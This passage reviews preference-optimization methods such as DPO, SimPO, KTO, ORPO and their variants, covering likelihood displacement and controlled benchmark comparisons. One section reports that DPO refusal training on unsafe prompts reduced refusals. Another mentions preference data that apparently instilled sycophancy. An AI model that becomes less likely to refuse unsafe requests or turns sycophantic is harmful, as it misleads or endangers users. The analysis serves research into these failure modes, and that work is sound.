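Here s_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and s_l is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition, under which the preferred response loses probability when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², but it uses embeddings instead of gradients. Computing the score takes one forward pass through the data and no training.

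To test the score, the researchers used it to rank pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO on each group. In every model they tested, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict these drops in probability.

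The score depends partly on response length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive. As an extreme case, suppose that every position has the same embedding, with norm 1. If the preferred response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 20, the score is 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. With the lengths swapped, it is 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. In the dataset's high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer, so the test does not separate the effect of similar content from the effect of length. Razin and colleagues also define a version of the score that divides by the lengths, which gives zero in both cases. They used this version to filter data in their next experiment.

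### Refusal training that reduced refusals

That experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each request from the model they were about to train, either Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used another model to classify each answer as a refusal or not. If one answer refused and the other complied, they labeled the refusal as preferred. If both refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the preferred answer. They then ran one epoch of DPO on about 370 of these pairs.

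The training made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The researchers trained only on unsafe prompts and labeled a refusal as the preferred response whenever there was one, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. Choosing at random between responses of the same kind led to similar results, so the reward model's scoring does not explain it either.

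Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" and "Never", because both answers refuse and the label doesn't show whether refusing is better than complying. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with two compliant answers.

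The analysis of squeezing favours on-policy pairs like these. But two samples from the same model tend to be alike, and that similarity raises the risk of displacement. When the researchers instead paired human-labelled refusals with compliant answers, drawn from a varied set of models, the preferred responses gained probability and refusals did not drop. The learning rate for those pairs was one-fifth as high, which may explain some of the difference.

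They then kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores. Training on these pairs prevented the drop and increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the drop returned when they kept more. Since 5% of the data is only about 18 pairs, the model also received far less training than before. Fewer updates alone would limit the drop but would not explain why refusals increased.

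Filtering this strictly discards most of the labels. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer's weights and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update without computing the gradient of a preference loss on the difficult pairs. Chen and colleagues report higher win rates than existing direct methods on several model families, after adjusting for answer length. However, they select pairs to which the reference model gives similar likelihoods, which is a different criterion from CHES because two answers with opposite meanings can be equally likely.

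### When a fall does harm

The harm from displacement depends largely on how many acceptable answers a prompt has. Many different short stories can satisfy a request for one, so probability that leaves the preferred response may well go to another good story, whereas a mathematics problem has so few acceptable answers that almost any shift away from a correct solution goes to a wrong one. Earlier studies had found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, which Razin and colleagues interpret as harmful displacement. They also acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement must often be harmless there.

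A developer therefore cannot tell from the log-probability of the preferred response whether a fall is harmful. The loss does not help either, because it decreased in both the harmless and the harmful runs. The refusal experiment was informative because the researchers sampled new answers and could easily classify them. For open-ended prompts, they could not say in general which kinds of response would gain probability, and they leave that question to future work.

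### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response to the preference loss, with a weight λ:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w | x)

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, identifies this combination as regularized preference optimization (RPO), also called DPO plus SFT. Razin and colleagues count DPO-Positive (DPOP) among the losses that add such a term.

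The extra likelihood term raises the preferred response's weight in the gradient from βσ(−m) to βσ(−m) + λ, where m is the margin, and leaves the rejected response's weight unchanged. With β = 0.1, the DPO weight is 0.05 when the margin is zero, so setting λ to 0.05 doubles the weight on the preferred response. This would have been enough to reverse the fall in the earlier numerical example of gradient entanglement. At a margin of 2, the DPO weight is only 0.012, and the same λ makes the preferred response's weight about five times the rejected one's. The likelihood term's relative weight therefore grows as the model learns to separate the pair, and the term continues to act as ordinary SFT after the preference gradient has become small.

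In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data increased refusals more. The researchers tried three values of λ for each model and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, so filtering was compared with a well-tuned baseline. The best value was 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT. This tenfold difference on the same task suggests that developers need to tune λ for each model.

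### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the downward push instead. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − f × β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The expression inside the sigmoid equals f times the DPO margin plus (1 − f) times the preferred response's implicit reward. DPO-Shift therefore contains its own likelihood term. Because this term is inside the sigmoid, its gradient shrinks along with the rest of the gradient once the model ranks the pair confidently.

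The effect is easiest to see when two responses are nearly the same. Yang and colleagues give an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers are "Female." If the two are identical, the DPO margin is always zero, so the pair has no effect on training. With f below 1, training on the pair raises the probability of "Female."

The drawback is that the gap between the two responses grows more slowly. In the earlier example, ‖g_w‖² was 1, ‖g_l‖² was 4 and the inner product was 1.5. The table shows how much the first step changes each log-probability at different values of f, in units of the learning rate times the DPO weight.

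| f | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.43 | −2.30 | +1.88 |
| 0.67 | 0.00 | −1.17 | +1.17 |
| 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |

Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to (1 − f) times the inner product. It changes a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly in proportion to (1 − f) times the inner product minus ‖g_l‖². They evaluated both quantities on UltraFeedback with a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. The log-probability quantity was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and the ranking quantity was negative for 81.7%. So for most pairs, DPO-Shift raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to DPO but worsens the ranking measure. Where the inner product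 is negative, DPO's downward push on the rejected response helps raise the preferred response's probability, so weakening that push makes the preferred response less likely than it would be under DPO.

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1, which lowers ranking accuracy only slightly. But in the table, f = 0.95 only slightly slows the fall in the preferred response's probability, so a strongly entangled pair would need a much lower value. They report that DPO-Shift can outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and that it consistently won their own head-to-head comparison.

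### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the penalty from which DPO derives. They replace the KL divergence with a more general measure of distance:

sum over responses y of π_ref(y | x) × f( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In this formula f is a function, whereas in DPO-Shift it is a constant. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset gives the same loss as the usual penalty, which covers every possible response.

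Under this narrower penalty, the function t log t has its minimum at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so the penalty is lowest when a response in the dataset has 37% of its reference probability. Some response outside the dataset may have a reward at least as high as any inside it, which is likely when the dataset has only two responses per prompt. In that case, the optimal model gives every response in the dataset, including the preferred one, at most 37% of its reference probability.

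Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. If r_w and r_l stand for the ratios of the two responses' probabilities to their reference probabilities, the loss is

L = −log σ( β × log(r_w)/r_w − β × log(r_l)/r_l )

This is DPO with each response's β divided by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. If the preferred response falls to half its reference probability, its effective β doubles, and Pipano and colleagues argue that this counteracts the fall.

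SquaredPO also changes the model much less before its updates fade. With β = 0.1 and an unchanged preferred response, DPO reaches a margin of 2 when the rejected response's log-ratio is −20. SquaredPO reaches the same margin at a log-ratio of about −2.2, where the rejected response still has 11% of its reference probability.

The protection is incomplete. With a minimum at 1, by the theorem, responses in the dataset end up with at most their reference probability, so their probability can still fall but no longer has to. The changing β also applies to the rejected response. When the preferred response is at half its reference probability and the rejected one is at a tenth, differentiating the loss shows that the downward push on the rejected response is about ten times as strong as the upward push on the preferred one. By the gradient entanglement condition, that imbalance makes a further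 fall in the preferred response more likely. Any benefit therefore seems more likely to come from the updates fading early.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They report less displacement than with DPO, more resistance to over-optimization, and competitive benchmark results.

Other changes to the DPO loss increase the weight on a pair's gradient. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response. On these pairs, DPO's updates can shrink before the trained model ranks the responses correctly. The paper's method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs. With β = 1 and a log-probability gap (preferred minus rejected) of −3 in the reference model and −1 in the trained model,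 this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. But the gradient's direction stays the same, so if the two responses' gradients overlap enough for the preferred response to lose probability under DPO, it will lose probability faster under HyPO.

### Accuracy losses despite a likelihood term

Keeping the preferred response's probability steady does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Yuan examined this in a preregistered study, fixing the analysis before seeing the main results. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO plus SFT on questions about company filings, using eight random seeds. Both parts of the loss used log-probabilities averaged over each response's tokens, with β and λ set to 0.5. Training adjusted small matrices added to eight of the model's 32 layers and left the original weights fixed.

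Of the 549 training pairs, 378 matched a long analytical answer with a shortened copy that lacked its numbers and dates. The other 171 matched a correct tool call (a structured request to run a program) with one that named the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight seeds, along with the change in the correct answer's log-probability per token.

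| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five category labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

Under the plan, an ability counted as preserved only if the confidence intervals for the change lay within five points of zero and the changes for at least seven of the eight seeds did too. Extraction passed. The tool-call task narrowly failed because one interval extended to −5.31. On the labelling task, every seed lost between 17 and 45 points.

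The training itself appeared to go well. The average margin reached about 7, and at every checkpoint more than 96% of it came from lowering the probability of the rejected responses. The average token in those responses became more than a million times less likely. The preferred responses finished close to their reference probabilities, as the likelihood term is meant to ensure. These figures were measured with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training. When the same adjustments were applied to the uncompressed model, the margin was about 3, and the probabilities of the preferred responses again ended nearly unchanged.

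Averaging over tokens can also make a change look small. Midway through training, the preferred responses' log-probability was 0.072 per token below the reference. With that average drop, a 200-token response would be almost two million times less likely than under the reference.

Some of the apparent damage was harmless because probability had moved to another form of the same answer, as with "Yes" and "yes". When the margin was near 3, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict scoring, but the model had often written "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting such variants raised accuracy to 98.8%.

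At the same stage, the model invented a label outside the permitted five in 19.6% of labelling cases, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, invented labels had fallen to 10.6% of answers, while valid but wrong labels had risen to 25.8%. Yuan suggests that labelling suffered because a bare label is so unlike the long analyses that dominated the preference data. But the extraction format was also absent from those data, and extraction barely changed. At least half of the extraction questions shared a company and filing section with a training pair, which may have helped.

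The changes in log-probability follow the same order as the changes in accuracy, but their sizes are a poor guide to the sizes of the accuracy losses. The correct label lost only 1.4 times as much log-probability per token as the correct tool call, but the accuracy loss was more than eight times as large. On extraction, incorrect alternatives lost more probability than the correct answer in all eight seeds, so the correct answer's relative position improved even though its probability fell.

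The preregistration gives these results more weight than an exploratory analysis would have, but Yuan fixed the plan after pilot runs with two of the eight seeds. Because training was deterministic, the main runs with those two seeds largely repeated the pilots. An analysis of only the other six seeds gives changes of −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points and leads to the same conclusions. The plan's dates also come from the project's own records and have no independent timestamp.

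The study has no run without the likelihood term, so it cannot show whether the term kept the preferred responses stable or what would have happened to accuracy without it. It also does not identify which part of the loss caused the damage. The downward push on rejected responses is an obvious candidate, since it accounts for nearly all of the margin. The likelihood term, which trained the model mostly on answers of about 200 words, could also have made a one-label answer less likely. Runs with λ set to zero, and with the likelihood loss alone, would help to separate these explanations.

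## Controlled comparisons of the losses on benchmarks

Researchers can attribute a result to a loss only if they change the loss and keep everything else the same. Readers can seldom compare new losses this way across the papers that introduce them, because each paper uses its own models, data and tests. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove those differences with about 240 training runs in a single code base, covering SFT, DPO, online reinforcement learning and many variants of DPO. SimPO, KTO and ORPO are among the best-known alternatives to DPO, and each drops something that DPO requires.

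### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, removes DPO's reference model. It compares log-probabilities per token and subtracts a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) × log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) × log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, while the rejected one has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The preferred response is more probable, but its average log-probability per token is lower, −1 against −0.75. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the expression inside the sigmoid is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The expression reaches zero when the preferred response's average is 0.25 higher than the rejected one's. The loss has no term that measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

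KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), keeps the reference model and removes the pairing. Each training example is a prompt with one response and a label of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Let r be the response's log-ratio, and let z be an estimate of the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. The loss for one example is

λ_good × [ 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) ] if the response is good

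λ_bad × [ 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) ] if the response is bad

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO that point is z, which training treats as a constant. The two λ weights let a developer penalize bad responses more heavily or make up for having few of them.

KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. At a margin of −5, DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.993. KTO's gradient includes the factor σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when r equals z and shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. For a good response with β(r − z) = −5, this factor is only 0.007. KTO therefore learns little from labels that strongly contradict the model, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also means it learns little from correct labels on difficult examples.

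ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. It adds a preference term to the likelihood loss on the preferred response:

L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ log σ( log [ p_w/(1 − p_w) ] − log [ p_l/(1 − p_l) ] )

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the preferred and rejected responses. In the SimPO example they are 0.37 and 0.47. With λ = 0.1, the likelihood term is 1 and the preference term is 0.093. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of 1.10 on raising log p_w and 0.11 on lowering log p_l. With this setting, ORPO is mostly SFT on the preferred responses, with a mild push away from the rejected ones. By the gradient entanglement condition, the preferred response's probability is unlikely to fall when the weights are this unequal.

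| Loss | One training example | Reference model | Separate SFT stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A preference pair | Yes | Usual |
| SimPO | A preference pair | No | Usual |
| KTO | One response, labelled good or bad | Yes | Usual |
| ORPO | A preference pair | No | Not needed |

### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. Li used the same optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs for every loss in the table. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

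| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5B, SFT beat all four preference losses, and SimPO trailed it by almost 16 points. At 7B, SimPO scored highest and SFT lowest, barely above the model's score before fine-tuning. SGRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, had the highest score at 1.5B, 58.0%, but took about six times as long as SFT, and Li did not run it on the larger models.

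Li attributes the reversal to model size. But at 7B, Li also switched from full fine-tuning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. To test whether this mattered, Li trained the 3B model both ways. The SFT score was 18.35% with full fine-tuning and 18.04% with LoRA, and the DPO score was 14.44% with full fine-tuning and 16.00% with LoRA. SimPO scored 6.90% either way. Li concludes that LoRA had no detectable effect.

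This is weak evidence about 7B, where Li had no full fine-tuning runs for comparison. The matching scores are also odd, because two runs that train different sets of weights would rarely get exactly the same number of questions right. Yet this happened with SimPO, and also with SFT, where Li's first full fine-tuning run at 3B scored 18.04% as well.

### Gold answers and self-generated pairs

A more serious difficulty is that SFT and the preference losses used different data. Li trained with SFT on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, but built the preference pairs from the model's own answers to the same questions. A difference in results between SFT and DPO may therefore reflect the source of the solutions as well as the loss.

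That difference could produce a reversal even if the losses were equally good. The dataset's solutions stay the same as models get larger, while the models' own answers improve. A model that solves 31% of the problems can learn a lot from correct solutions, but one that already solves 76% may gain little from imitating them, and could get worse if it normally writes out more steps than they do. Pairs of its own answers can still contrast a better attempt with a worse one.

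Running SFT on the preferred responses from Li's pairs would separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. If this also raised the 7B model's score by about eight points, the data would explain most of the gain. Comparisons among DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO do not have this problem.

Li tested the 0.5B model with no worked examples in the prompt and the 1.5B and 7B models with eight. The losses could therefore rank differently at 0.5B and 7B partly because of the prompts.

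### Correct answers in the wrong format

The scores so far use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Li also reports flexible scores, which count a correct number in other positions. The 3B figures in this table come from Li's first set of runs.

| Model and training | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
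| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 3B model scored low before training almost entirely because of formatting. SFT and DPO raised its strict score but lowered its flexible score by 19 and 20 points, respectively. A developer who looked only at the strict scores would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model better at the task, when by the flexible measure it had become considerably worse.

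Under flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first place to fourth at 7B, less than a point above SFT. The order of SFT and DPO still reverses with model size, from a 5.8-point SFT lead at 1.5B to a 4.7-point DPO lead at 7B.

Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to exceptionally well-formatted answers and suggests that training without a reference model encourages good formatting. But a correct, well-formatted answer should normally be accepted under both rules. Flexible scoring usually takes the last number in the response, so a strict score five points above the flexible one suggests that the model often gave the correct answer in the right place and then kept writing. If so, SimPO may have made the 7B model worse at stopping.

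The 7B scores are also noisier than they look. Repeated runs of SFT, DPO and SimPO showed no variation because a software fault fed the data in the same order every time, making the repeats copies of a single run. Li found and disclosed the fault, fixed it, and repeated the 1.5B runs and some at 3B, but not those at 7B. The test has 1,319 questions, so for two scores near 85%, sampling error alone gives their difference a standard error of about 1.4 points, if the errors are independent. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance.

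The losses differed much less on other tests. At 1.5B, Li measured five methods on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. SFT scored highest at 27.0%, SimPO came second, and DPO scored lowest at 26.5%. This 0.5-point range is smaller than the standard error of one score, so the ranking is not meaningful. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained 1.5B model averaged within 0.3 points of the model before training. The large differences between losses therefore come from one benchmark, where the training questions were of the same kind as the test questions and the scoring rule depends heavily on format.

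### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. None of the alternatives scored significantly higher than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about one percentage point and model size by about 50, and advises developers to use ordinary DPO.

The estimate of one point is hard to reconcile with the results. ORPO averaged 53.9%, and DPOP, which adds a likelihood term, averaged 53.6%. Both beat DPO by about four points, but neither difference was significant after Li corrected for 19 comparisons, which lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026.

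With five runs per variant and a standard deviation of 2 points, a true gain must be nearly seven points for a test this strict to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li states that the design could detect gains of one point, but that would require many more runs. The experiment therefore shows that no variant beats DPO by a very large amount on this task, but it doesn't settle whether ORPO and DPOP are better. Both include a likelihood term, which may explain their higher scores, since SFT also beat DPO at this size.

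The spread between seeds also needs explaining. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants finished with identical losses for all five seeds, presumably because of the same fault in data ordering. Models that are trained identically and generate answers deterministically should get identical scores, but Li lists a spread of at least 0.6 points for every variant. If the spread does not reflect independent runs, the p-values mean little.

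SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li describes using each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues, following the SimPO paper's recommendations, used β = 2.0 with the same γ. The difference in β matters a great deal because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. To reach the target margin, the preferred response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected response's by 0.25 with β = 2.0, but by 5 with β = 0.1. A gap of 5 means that the average preferred token is about 150 times as probable as the average rejected one.

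The weight on a pair therefore hardly falls as training proceeds. It is 0.62 when the two averages are equal, and with β = 0.1 it is still 0.60 when the preferred response leads by 1 per token. With β = 2.0, the same lead would reduce it to 0.18. Li's SimPO runs thus kept giving substantial weight to pairs that the model already ranked correctly. This could partly explain why the 3B model ended below its starting score, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the same settings gave the highest strict score at 7B.

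Li's study is a single-author preprint, and these problems may have had little outside scrutiny. Li released the code, configurations and raw outputs, so other researchers can check them. The study used about 235 GPU-hours, which Li prices at roughly $705, so adding the missing control, SFT on self-generated answers, would be cheap.

### When the two losses are nearly the same

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, avoided the mismatch in data by using the same information for both losses. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. SFT used the correct label as its target, while DPO used the correct label as the preferred response and the incorrect one as the rejected response.

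The methods reached similar accuracy, with 89.87% for SFT alone, 89.46% for DPO alone, and 90.05% for nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from one run, and the combined model trained for more epochs in total than the SFT-only model. Two other choices had larger effects, as increasing the training data from 2,830 to 283,000 examples raised SFT accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%, and full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about two points.

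The small difference between SFT and DPO follows from the mathematics. Let d be the logit of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. With only two labels, the softmax gives the correct label a probability of σ(d), so the SFT loss is −log σ(d). Feng and Yang's version of DPO has no reference model, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly d. Their DPO loss is therefore

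L = −log σ(βd)

which is the SFT loss with d rescaled. With β = 0.2, DPO presses harder on examples that the model already classifies confidently. At d = 4, the gradient with respect to d has size 0.062 under DPO and 0.018 under SFT. But both losses push d in the same direction on every example. The experiment confirms that DPO can work without prior SFT when a task has two possible answers. It reveals little about longer responses, where many answers lie outside the pair.

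Feng and Yang's second task was closer to ordinary text generation. Given the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet, the model had to write the other eleven. For DPO, the preferred response was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected one was the model's. Feng and Yang scored the outputs with chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters. DPO raised the score over SFT by 0.19 with 97 pairs from the sonnets in the SFT data, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from sonnets held out of SFT. The standard deviation from random sampling was also 0.28, so neither gain is convincing.

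They then kept up to five rejected continuations for each of the 65 held-out prompts, which gave 325 pairs. The model scored best before any DPO training. The extra pairs repeated the same 65 preferred responses, so they added only more examples of the model's own bad answers.

### A collapse under ORPO

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the losses by training three small instruction-tuned models on versions of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. GPT-5.4-mini graded the models' answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, which range from mathematics to roleplay. The table gives average scores out of 10.

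| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Most scores changed little, but ORPO severely damaged the Llama model and, to a lesser extent, the Qwen model. Llama's score fell in all eight question categories, so the damage was not limited to one skill.

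The learning rate is the most likely cause of the collapse under ORPO. Sinha and colleagues ran ORPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DPO, SimPO and KTO (5 × 10⁻⁷). The lower rate may also explain why those three losses changed the scores so little. But the learning rate alone doesn't explain the collapse, because SmolLM3 was almost unharmed by the same ORPO settings, and PPO left all three models close to their starting scores at 3 × 10⁻⁶. ORPO's strong likelihood term may also have contributed, since it trained models that already gave good answers to imitate those in UltraFeedback, with no reference model to limit how far they moved. ORPO had the highest average of the twenty variants in Li's comparison, so the loss does not always cause collapse. Running ORPO at the lower rate and DPO at the higher one would test the learning-rate explanation.

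Sinha and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using the models' internal activations. On the Llama model before training, the best probe was 84.4% accurate. Accuracy fell to 80.3% after DPO and 78.6% after ORPO, barely changed after SimPO, at about 84.6%, and rose to 95.8% after KTO. They also used a second method to split the activations into separate features, and found that ORPO weakened the feature they tracked in Llama and Qwen, the two models it damaged.

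These internal measurements do not predict answer quality. DPO lowered probe accuracy on Llama but slightly raised its MT-Bench score, while KTO gave the highest probe accuracy on every model without improving any of the scores. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's high probe accuracy to a heavier penalty on bad responses, but their listed settings give good and bad responses equal weight. They also drew each probe's test pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method, so KTO's pairs may have been easier to tell apart. They describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, and it does not show why ORPO failed.

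### Which stage sets a model's stances

Benchmark scores do not measure the positions a model takes on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues asked their models 550 such questions throughout training, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. In one SFT run, the share of neutral answers about immigration nearly peaked within the first 9% of training.

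The models shifted toward the stance most common in their training demonstrations. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, were neutral, and models trained on it became more neutral. In Alpaca, a dataset generated by a language model, 67% were supportive, and models trained on it gave more supportive answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach political positions.

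The small effect of preference training on the same questions is partly specific to DPO. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, while DPO's largest listed shift was 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues describe all of these shifts as minimal, although 0.27 is not far below some of the SFT changes they call large.

The researchers wrote a new dataset to test whether the preference pairs or the losses limited the changes in the models' positions. A larger model answered 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answers as preferred, and the other marked the opposing answers. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53 in Llama-3-3B, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When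 the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

The comparison between labels is informative because the prompts and answers were identical. The comparison between losses is much weaker because DPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for SimPO and PPO. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO stops changing the model once the model reaches the target margin γ. But they found that changing γ made little difference, and SimPO moved the model further than DPO on UltraFeedback despite its lower learning rate. The ordering of the losses seems to depend on the data as well as the settings.

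### Better answers or a wider gap

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on simple simulated problems and on language models. Sampling responses from the current model helped, as did using a negative gradient, which directly lowers the probability of some responses. Methods with either feature tended to beat likelihood training on a fixed dataset, particularly when the best responses were unlikely under the starting model.

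The earlier four-token example shows why a negative gradient can be necessary. If training only pushes up the preferred token, which starts at a probability of 0.10, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1.46. The rejected token's log-probability also rises, at a rate of 0.55, because both tokens gain probability as the most likely token loses it. Adding a downward push on the rejected token makes it fall, but slows the preferred token's rise to 0.91, so raising one and lowering the other partly conflict even in this simple case.

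Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about what matters in the preference pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. They argue that a wide quality gap between the two helps mainly because the preferred responses then tend to be better. They also show that DPO with fresh on-policy samples behaves much like SFT on the preferred responses.

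Geng, Ivison and colleagues report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training can work even when both responses are poor. They trained an 8B model on pairs in which a 3B model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5B model wrote the rejected one. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an open model built from the same base, but its developers used much stronger models for supervision. SFT on such weak responses could make a model worse.

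A simple case shows how both results on weak data could arise. Suppose the 8B model makes an arithmetic slip in 10% of its solutions, the 3B model in 20% and the 1.5B model in 30%. Imitating the 3B model would raise the 8B model's rate towards 20%. But slips are more common in the rejected responses than in the preferred ones, so a preference loss pushes the 8B model away from slips and can lower its rate below 10%.

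The two papers are easier to reconcile when we consider where the rejected responses come from. In Swamy and colleagues' special case, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the model being trained and every pair has the same weight, so the push to lower its probability averages to zero. Only the preferred responses then affect the average update, so the result depends on their quality. In Geng and colleagues' pairs, both responses come from other models, so the downward push does not cancel and the model being trained learns from the difference between those two models.

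That difference can include traits other than quality. In Olmo 3's preference data, which use the same approach, the difference seems to have included sycophancy. In Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs, the answers differed mainly in stance, and DPO changed the model's stance accordingly.

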